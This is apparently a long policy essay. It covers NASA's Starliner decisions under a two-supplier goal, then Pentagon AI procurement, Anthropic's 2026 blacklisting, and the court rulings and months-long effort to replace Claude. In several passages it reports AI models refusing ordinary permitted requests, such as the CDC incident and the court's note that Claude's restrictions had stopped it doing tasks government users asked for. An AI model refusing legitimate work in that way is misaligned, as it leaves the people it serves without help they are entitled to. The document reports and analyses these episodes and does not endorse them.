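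In February 2025 NASA appointed a team to investigate the crewed flight. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and NASA released the report a year later. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said in NASA's announcement that the agency had let its goal of having two suppliers "influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission". Isaacman had twice flown on Crew Dragon as a private astronaut, so he was not a neutral judge of the two companies. But the investigators had finished their report the month before he took office.

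Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that Starliner's thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. Isaacman (2026) wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff, that investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained, and that some got the immediate cause wrong. The most serious decision came before the crewed launch, when NASA accepted the thruster risk anyway. The investigators concluded that by doing so without resolving the heating problem, NASA had misjudged how severe the danger was.

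Days before the planned launch, the rocket returned to its processing building for an unrelated repair, and engineers happened to find a helium leak and a "design vulnerability" in Starliner's propulsion system. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* recounts that NASA and Boeing went ahead. Starliner also lacked the required backups for the engine firing that brings a capsule out of orbit. SpaceQ (2026) reports that this flaw had existed since early in the design, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

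Once the crew was at the station, the argument turned to whether they should return on Starliner. The investigators found that crew safety remained the main subject of the meetings, but some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Some also thought that program managers and Boeing were lobbying for Starliner instead of analyzing the data. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", and people yelled in meetings.

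Even so, NASA made the cautious choice. It evidently did not base every decision on the wish to keep Boeing. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that monitors NASA, praised the agency for putting the astronauts' safety first, according to The Spokesman-Review.

### Why the mishap took 21 months to classify

NASA's most serious label for an accident is Type A mishap. It covers accidents that involve more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected loss of controlled flight, among others. The 2024 flight appeared to meet both criteria, with costs of about $200 million, but NASA took 21 months to apply the label.

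The inspector general attributes NASA's decision not to declare a mishap to ambiguities in the agency's reporting rules. Isaacman wrote in his letter that concern for Starliner's reputation also influenced the decision. Both explanations could be true, but the rules had not prevented quick action before. Early in 2020, NASA classified the problems on Starliner's first uncrewed test as a "high visibility close call", a label for events that could have become serious mishaps. In 2024, it did not apply even that label to the problems on a flight with two people on board.

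A Type A mishap requires an independent investigation, but because the declaration was delayed, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew got home.

### How the pressure works

The two-supplier goal began as a sensible response to the loss of the shuttle. Isaacman wrote in his letter that it became "a national imperative" never again to accept a gap in America's ability to launch people. Then one of the program's two suppliers fell behind. Rejecting its Starliner capsule would have meant abandoning the goal, so each decision about a valve or a thruster also became a decision about the policy. Witnesses described to investigators a belief that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Managers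 in that position have a reason to interpret uncertain evidence in the weaker supplier's favor.

A little algebra separates a defensible version of this from a dangerous one. Suppose a manager approves a flight when

p × L < B

where p is the chance of losing the crew, L is the harm if that happens and B is the benefit of the flight. If canceling would also cost NASA its second supplier, the manager has something more to protect. Call its value R, and the condition becomes

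p × L < B + R

If R is as large as B, the manager will accept twice the risk. That can be reasonable if NASA makes the trade openly and the astronauts know about it, since a second spacecraft may protect later crews. It is dangerous, however, if the wish to keep the supplier lowers the estimate of p, because then nobody realizes they have accepted more risk. The thruster decision looks more like the second case, because the investigators faulted NASA for misjudging the danger.

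R also depends on p. A capsule that is likely to fail isn't much of a backup, so a manager who approves a doubtful spacecraft for the sake of redundancy may be giving up safety for protection that doesn't exist. In the summer of 2024, for example, NASA could not have relied on Starliner to rescue a stranded Dragon crew.

### How much of the blame belongs to the policy?

Overconfidence in Boeing is another explanation for what went wrong, and it fits the early years best. NASA trusted the company's experience and its use of parts that had already flown, and it accepted launch schedules that the inspector general calls unrealistic. But by 2024 NASA had seen thrusters fail on both of Starliner's earlier flights and valves jam before one of them, so Boeing's reputation can hardly explain why managers accepted the thrusters for a third flight.

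The contract is a more likely explanation, and Isaacman lists it first among the root causes. Boeing owned Starliner and NASA was buying a ride, so NASA deliberately limited its involvement in the design. Isaacman says this "limited-touch" approach left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft to certify it confidently. NASA also had a limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training but did not use it, so it never fully analyzed the failures in those simulations.

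But SpaceX worked under the same kind of contract. The 2019 audit found that both companies had significant problems with parachutes, propulsion and launch abort systems, and NASA certified SpaceX the following year. A hands-off contract makes the buyer depend heavily on the supplier's engineering. The investigators found that Boeing's engineering was inadequate and that the company didn't supervise its subcontractors enough. The contract also doesn't excuse decisions about dangers that NASA already knew of, such as the overheating thrusters.

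The Starliner program was under severe schedule pressure. In the five years before the crewed flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. It scheduled more than thirty launch attempts for that flight, which Isaacman says caused "decision fatigue". Yet Crew Dragon was already flying, so another Starliner delay would not have left the station without American crews. Much of the pressure must therefore have come from the commitment to a second supplier. Boeing's losses, which reached about $2 billion, and the station's approaching retirement probably added to it.

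Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The faulty hardware was mostly the result of Boeing's engineering and a contract that kept NASA from seeing that work clearly. Overconfidence also made NASA less inclined to look. The two-supplier policy did not cause the thrusters to overheat, but it was probably the biggest reason NASA was willing to put astronauts on a spacecraft with a known problem. Schedule pressure was nearly as important. The policy and unclear rules both contributed to the late mishap declaration. These judgments about motive rest largely on interviews conducted after the flight had gone wrong, when people may have remembered their doubts as firmer than they were.

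NASA would have faced this kind of pressure with a single supplier too. SpaceQ notes that investigators of the Challenger and Columbia disasters also cited schedule pressure, and the shuttle was then NASA's only way to launch astronauts. An agency with one spacecraft has to stop flying if it rejects that spacecraft. Having Crew Dragon should have made it easier for NASA to reject Starliner, and it did once the crew had reached the station. But before launch, the determination to have two suppliers took away much of NASA's freedom to reject the spacecraft.

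### Keeping Boeing without flying a crew

NASA has kept Boeing as a supplier. In November 2025, it cut its firm order for Starliner missions from six to four and decided that the next one would carry only cargo (NASA, 2025). In a June 2026 audit, the inspector general still thought NASA was committing money too early, and questioned $127.9 million in payments for flights that might never happen. Three months later, NASA said it would use its options for a fifth and sixth flight after all, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026).

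The case for keeping a second supplier of crew capsules is weaker than it was in 2014, because the International Space Station is due to close around 2030. Emily B expects Boeing and SpaceX to hand over to each other only three times before then, while the original plan implied dozens of handovers. But SpaceX reportedly plans to retire Dragon by 2030, which could leave Boeing's Starliner as the only American capsule serving the station.

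NASA is now keeping Boeing in the program without yet trusting it to carry astronauts. The cargo flight, planned for December 2026 or January 2027, will test changes that reduce heating around the thrusters. If the thrusters fail again, no crew will be on board. Boeing must then finish redesigning the valves, and NASA does not expect to fly astronauts on the spacecraft until 2028.

### What to look for in AI purchasing

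The Pentagon has also publicly promised not to depend on one supplier. That promise could put similar pressure on officials to admit or keep a weak AI model so that the number of suppliers doesn't fall. The agreements of May 2026 don't show whether this has happened. Starliner's history suggests some signs auditors could look for, although each could also have an innocent explanation.

| Starliner | Possible sign in AI purchasing | Innocent explanation |
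|---|---|---|
| NASA flew a crew with a thruster problem it had not resolved | Officials approve a model for a sensitive task after it fails a test they had set in advance | The test was faulty or did not fit the task |
| Some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe | Testers have to prove a model dangerous before anyone will hold it back | The task is low-risk and mistakes are easy to reverse |
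| NASA paid Boeing extra to keep it in the program | One developer gets extra money or repeated extensions that its rivals don't | The agency is openly paying for a standby |
| NASA did not declare a mishap | The weaker model's errors get a milder label than the same errors from another model | Other software caused the errors |

The best way to tell whether the wish for a second supplier lowered the standard is to ask whether officials would have approved the model if they already had two better ones. To answer that, an auditor would need every model's results on the same task, the passing score and the date when officials set it, and the written reasons for any exception. The government can produce these records only if it has the staff to run the tests.

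The Pentagon's eight agreements do not remove the pressure. If only two models are authorized for a classified task, rejecting one leaves a single supplier, as rejecting Starliner would have done. The Pentagon could still give the weaker model low-stakes work while its developer fixes the problems, much as NASA is doing with Starliner's cargo flight.

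## Does competition among suppliers strengthen or weaken AI developers' safety limits?

A supplier can refuse a buyer's terms more easily when the buyer has no other supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic was the only developer whose models the Pentagon could use for classified work, and it refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and reached a deal with OpenAI the same day. Competition played some part in this, but so did threats that no ordinary customer could make.

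### What economic theory predicts

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it will have if the talks fail. A sole supplier that rejects a new term will often keep the order, because the buyer would otherwise have to go without. Once a rival can do the same work, a supplier that rejects the term may lose the whole order.

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers are competing for an order that will bring a total profit of 100. The government asks for a new contract term, and accepting it would cost a developer 30, perhaps because employees quit or other customers leave. If both developers give the same answer, they share the order equally. If only one accepts, it gets the whole order. One developer's profit then depends on both answers:

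| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | 50 | 0 |
| Developer accepts | 70 | 20 |

Each supplier does better by accepting, whatever its rival does, so both accept and get 20 each. They would each get 50 if both refused, but neither can count on the other to refuse, and a pact to do so might break antitrust law.

Competition helps the government get almost any term it wants, whether that is developers dropping a limit on surveillance or providing safety tests that cost 30 to run. It helped produce durable engines in the same way once the Air Force asked for them.

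A split award weakens this pressure. Suppose a developer that accepts alone gets 60 percent of the order, and the one that refuses still gets 40 percent:

| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | 50 | 40 |
| Developer accepts | 30 | 20 |

Now both do better by refusing. In general, a developer accepts when

c < s

where c is the cost of accepting the term and s is the extra profit from the larger share of the order it wins by accepting. In the first table s is 50, and in the second it is only 10. The guaranteed share that keeps a second supplier in business also makes it easier for that supplier to resist the buyer, whether the buyer is asking for less caution or more.

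A second source may not be worth having even for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) modeled multistage defense procurement and found that a second production source is often of limited value. In many cases, expected welfare (the overall benefit, net of costs) was lower than with a sole source. One reason this can happen is that a company has less to gain from investing in a design if it expects to share production. The result applies only loosely to AI, where the second supplier brings its own model. But a developer might also spend less preparing a model for secret military work if it expected a rival to take the business soon after.

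The example leaves out two things that mattered in 2026. A developer may care more about keeping a safety limit than about the whole order, and a government can do worse to a supplier than stop buying from it.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In other ways these terms were looser than the ones for commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

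In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

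Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy in January 2026. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes an AI strategy memo in which Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told it to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that declines a lawful request also limits lawful use.

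When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

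Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two laws. Just Security, a national security law site, found no public record of the Pentagon having used the older law against any company.

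OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By March 2, Altman had announced amendments to the deal, including new language against domestic surveillance.

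The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4, the day the company received its letter of designation. Michael emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who interprets and enforces the terms

Both developers can point to language about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they differ in who decides whether a use is allowed and what the developer can do if it disagrees.

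| | Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Refers to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted a prohibition it could enforce itself | Mainly the government |
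| How the developer can enforce it | By contract only | By contract, and through filters and monitoring that OpenAI says it controls |

Tillipman points to two weaknesses in the OpenAI wording. The Pentagon itself interprets the authorities that the phrase about applicable laws refers to, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument when a wider search happens to produce information about particular Americans. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, but without the full text, outsiders can't tell how that would work after a law changed. OpenAI also says Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

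Anthropic's terms were stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had fewer ways to enforce them. Once Claude was running on a Pentagon system, the company could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government's version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. Its remaining influence came from training, which affects which requests a model will refuse. OpenAI accepted broader terms but says it runs its models only in the cloud, where it can update the filters and check whether anyone has crossed its red lines. If OpenAI can use these controls against the Pentagon's wishes, it may have a stronger practical check than Anthropic had.

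Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". A safety filter that depends on the customer tolerating it is weaker when the customer can use a rival's model without such a filter.

The contract offers little help in an emergency. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Many AI deals reportedly use more flexible "other transaction" agreements, in which the parties write their own dispute rules. Either way, a ruling could come months after the disputed surveillance or strike.

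### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has proposed a similar standard for civilian agencies. Tillipman reports that its draft clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". The clause was still a draft in March 2026.

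An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why an agency might want a clause that forbids every refusal based on company policy. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about subjects that a chatbot should not discuss with everyone. But Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A narrower clause could also have required the developer to fix wrongful refusals quickly.

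The draft's wording matters because few statutes specify what an AI model must refuse. Much of what developers call safety, including caution about dangerous biology, is company policy. Under a literal reading of the clause, those safeguards could count as defects. The clause would also reduce the number of government customers willing to reward caution. A careful developer can still compete for civilian work if the Pentagon demands permissive terms but the health and tax agencies don't. If they all do, the developer has to accept those terms or leave the federal market.

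### Did rivals make refusal cheap to punish?

The most direct evidence that competition put pressure on developers' safety limits is Hegseth's remark about other vendors, which he made while demanding that Anthropic give up its limits. He added that the other companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI then accepted the general standard Anthropic had rejected. Altman described similar pressure on OpenAI, telling employees that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was guessing about a competitor and had a deal to defend, but the belief that a rival will give in is enough to weaken a developer's resolve.

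The argument has gaps. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the customer, so competition did not change its terms. OpenAI kept its filters and later added a restriction. On February 24, the Pentagon had no other model ready for classified use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. The lack of a substitute may explain why Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act, since a buyer that has one does not need to force its supplier to stay.

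Competition might therefore have made the dispute milder. With a second model already authorized and tested, the Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly handover, and Anthropic would have lost a contract without getting a label that frightened its other customers. But it would still have lost its influence over how the military used AI, so for someone who valued the two limits, the result would have been much the same.

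### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon or forbid a kind of surveillance, but neither has such control over Anthropic's board. If one company supplies the only model on a classified network, its usage policy works like a law for everyone on that network, and its executives can change it without asking anyone. Anthropic's limits may have been wise, but another supplier could just as easily forbid the use of its model for military aid to a country it disliked.

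A veto can also be dangerous in itself. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their red lines. Commanders facing an incoming missile would not have time for that. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic knew the Pentagon made the military decisions and that the company had never objected to particular operations. The court record contains no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop an operation.

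People who hold this view see having several suppliers as a safeguard. They argue that it lets an elected government overrule one company's preferences by buying from another, and that it keeps any executive from gaining power over the military merely by building the best model.

The argument applies more strongly to Anthropic's limit on surveillance than to its limit on autonomous weapons. A company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, though it may have good reason to worry that Congress has not caught up with the technology. Autonomous weapons raise a political question too, but Amodei also made the engineering claim that Claude was not reliable enough for that use. The maker of a product knows things about its failures that the buyer doesn't. An engine company can refuse to certify an engine for some maneuver without taking control of the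 Air Force. Testing both Claude and a rival's model on the task would answer an objection about reliability, but simply hiring the rival would not, because its model may be just as unreliable.

Requiring that the government's use be lawful does not settle the question either, because a legal action can still be a bad use of an unreliable machine. In secret operations, the executive branch is also often the only body that can interpret the law. The democratic argument against company vetoes would be much stronger if Congress had written rules for using AI in surveillance and weapons. Without such rules, removing a company's veto often leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the tool.

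### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the law required, and got opposite results.

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's rationale came entirely from a four-page memo by Michael, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer defended that claim. Claude does not change once it is running on a Pentagon system, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

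Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic also did not fit the older law's definition, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier, but found everything it did beyond that unlawful.

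On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under a 2018 supply chain law with a broader definition, and the court had refused in April to suspend it during the case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the danger was "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also thought the president and the defense secretary should be the ones to balance the competing risks.

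Anthropic had also told this court it had no hidden switch. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary on a small website, quotes the majority's central point, that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority assumed the company had noble intentions. It also held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

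Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as a law about sabotage and deception. She wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also argued that, under the ruling, whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming the next national security threat.

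The two rulings conflict less on the technology than they first appear to. Lin was mostly concerned with the model already in use, which Anthropic could not alter, while the D.C. Circuit majority was worried about the next one. The majority's concern applies to every developer, because each trains new versions and none can fully predict how its model will behave. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Buying eight models instead of one gives a buyer more choice, but the buyer still cannot see how any of them works.

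On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

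### How strong is the government's lever?

The Pentagon is a small customer for AI developers. Its 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI each had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, and the government may spend less than that. Fortune put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in December 2026. The full $200 million would be 0.4 percent of that, or 0.2 percent a year if spread over two years. The Pentagon also does not dominate the AI market as the Air Force dominated the market for fighter engines.

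A developer might still want the work for its prestige, or because it expects military spending on AI to grow. But the threat of losing 0.4 percent of revenue would not normally make a company abandon a principle or spend heavily on new safety tests.

The designation was a much bigger threat. It barred the military's contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, and Hegseth had originally announced that they could not deal with Anthropic at all. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including restrictions that Lin later struck down, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

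The earlier formula needs another term to account for this. A developer now accepts when

c < s + D

where D is the harm the government can do to the developer's other business. With a contract alone, the government can win only terms that are cheap for the developer to accept. If D runs into billions, it can win very costly ones, and even a guaranteed share of the order gives the developer little protection.

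Part of the harm comes from caution among companies that the rules may not cover. Before Lin first blocked the government's actions, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about them. One partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. After the appeals court decisions in April, the trade publication MeriTalk explained that defense contractors could still use Claude for anything other than Pentagon work. Yet *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors in the fall to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor that uses AI throughout its business, keeping Claude out of Pentagon projects alone may cost more than dropping it.

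A developer keeps some bargaining power with the government as long as its rivals cannot match what it sells. In April, weeks after calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk, the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had already begun using it.

Rival suppliers and the threat of designation together put pressure on Anthropic. The rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, and the threat gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. The threat probably mattered more to other developers, who could see that they stood to lose much more than a contract. A government could make the same threat in a market with only one supplier, although it would find it harder to blacklist a company it could not replace.

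### Has a government used rivals to get more safety?

There seems to be no public example of a government telling an AI developer that it would buy from a competitor unless the developer tested its model more thoroughly, disclosed more or improved its security, though in theory this should work. The best-documented safety measures in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies came about in other ways.

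While Anthropic was the only developer on the classified networks, it went through its 18-month security vetting, and the Pentagon tested each version of Claude. These were conditions of entry, which a buyer can impose whether it has one supplier or eight. They worked because the Pentagon was willing to keep a model out until it passed.

OpenAI's amendments come closest to showing competition strengthening a safety limit, but developers were competing for the public and for employees. People switched to Claude because they objected to OpenAI's deal, and staff at OpenAI and Google openly sided with a rival. Within days, OpenAI had added a restriction that the Pentagon had not requested. Consumers bring in far more money than the Pentagon's contracts, so it makes sense that they could influence a developer's terms. But they are an unreliable check on secret work, because they could read only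 the parts of the contract that OpenAI published and will not see how the military uses the model.

A government that wanted more caution could use the same competitive pressure by giving a larger share of its contracts to the developer that reports failures fastest or lets government testers in earliest. Either the extra work would have to be worth enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, or the requirement would have to be cheap to meet. Disclosure is a good requirement to reward because it costs a developer much less than rebuilding a model.

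### How Grok got in

The Pentagon's decision to admit xAI's Grok gives some idea of what it was rewarding. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologized and blamed a software change. Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company. In January 2026, while regulators in several countries were looking into sexualized images that Grok had made of real people, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. It appeared on GenAI.mil that August.

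Those failures happened in a public product, and a government version can behave quite differently, as the CDC learned with Claude. Officials may have tested Grok thoroughly and found it good enough for drafting memos and searching documents. Military users also liked its speed.

The need for a backup does not explain the decision to add Grok very well, since the portal would have had Gemini and ChatGPT anyway. An auditor could therefore examine that decision to check whether officials held a third model to the same standard as the first two.

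Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, government customers who had praised Claude's performance, and two openly stated limits on use. The Pentagon removed Claude and admitted a model with a much worse public record, whose developer, in Altman's view, would agree to anything. The bitterness of the dispute with Anthropic explains some of this difference in treatment. But other developers could reasonably conclude that accepting the Pentagon's terms mattered more than a history of safe behavior.

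## What did it take for the Pentagon to replace its only classified AI model?

When Hegseth told the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, to drop Claude, the department had contracts with three other developers of advanced AI, but none had a model ready to take over Claude's classified work. Moving Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform, to other models took roughly three to five months, and moving everything else took more than six. Those months are a fair measure of the disadvantage of depending on one supplier, although the Pentagon set the deadline itself and could have allowed more time.

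### Four contracts and one working model

Under contracts from July 2025, the Pentagon paid Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to each develop prototypes of AI tools, for uses from logistics to combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on these contracts, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The prototypes later became the basis for tools on the classified networks, but in early 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still worked only on unclassified systems.

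Anthropic had passed the Pentagon's security reviews for classified work in late 2024, before any of these contracts existed. Its use of Amazon's cloud helped. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites a defense official who said that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on that cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud program. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. The Pentagon's earlier choice of cloud suppliers therefore favored Anthropic over the other developers.

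Michael acknowledged that Claude had also become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside users (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026). Another official conceded that rivals "are just behind" in specialized government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

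Security rules for secret data explain only part of the delay, because new models were slow to reach the unclassified networks too. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude out. In February, an official said that more models should be widely available on the portal before summer. By May, over 1.3 million people had used it, according to DefenseScoop, and all of them depended on Google. After signing the eight agreements that month, Michael promised that the department would "never again" be "single-threaded with any one model", as quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. ChatGPT and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil, the department's most widely used AI portal, until August 31, more than 13 months after their developers had won contracts.

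### Fighting a war with a banned model

The Pentagon was at war with Iran for part of its six-month phase-out of Claude and kept using the model in that war. An official told Defense One that parts of U.S. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had used Claude and other AI tools in the campaign (*Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology*, 2026). The official did not expect the ban to harm operations, since the command had many such tools, but said it was unrealistic to expect replacing Claude to be quick or easy.

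Officials who had called Claude a danger to national security had no replacement ready. By early March the Pentagon had agreements with both OpenAI and xAI for classified work, but its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In late May the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

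Hegseth's original six-month deadline was August 27, but it slipped twice. On March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered removal within 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. A second memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days and moved it to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how slowly the Air Force passed the order on. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On July 9 its research laboratory asked contractors to list every use of Anthropic products by August 1 and remove them by September 1.

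Even compiling the list could be difficult. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that contractors could also struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

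Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Starting there makes sense if the main danger is Claude itself. If an unfamiliar replacement is more dangerous, those systems should have changed last, after months of using the replacement elsewhere. Davies partly allowed for this risk by permitting exemptions for mission-critical activities that had no viable alternative, though only she could grant them.

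Staff complied slowly, and some hoped the dispute would end before they had to. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some were delaying because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the change, betting on a settlement. In some offices, people who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One senior official sympathized but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

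### What the Pentagon had to redo

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a person close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models". The slow work is in everything people have built around the model. Public accounts give a rough idea of how long each part takes, but these times can't be added to get a total because much of the work can happen at the same time.

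| Task | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Getting security approval for the new model on each classified network | One contractor executive predicted 12 to 18 months; Maven's change took about three to five months in all |
| Integration | Connecting the model to military data and to the intelligence agencies' systems | Minutes to install the model, but more than a month before the transition could begin |
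| Prompts and tools | Rewriting instructions, workflows and agents built around Claude | Probably weeks for a simple workflow and months for a large platform |
| Testing | Checking that the new model does the military's tasks properly | At least 12 weeks |
| Training users | Learning what the new model does well and where it fails | Probably months of regular use |

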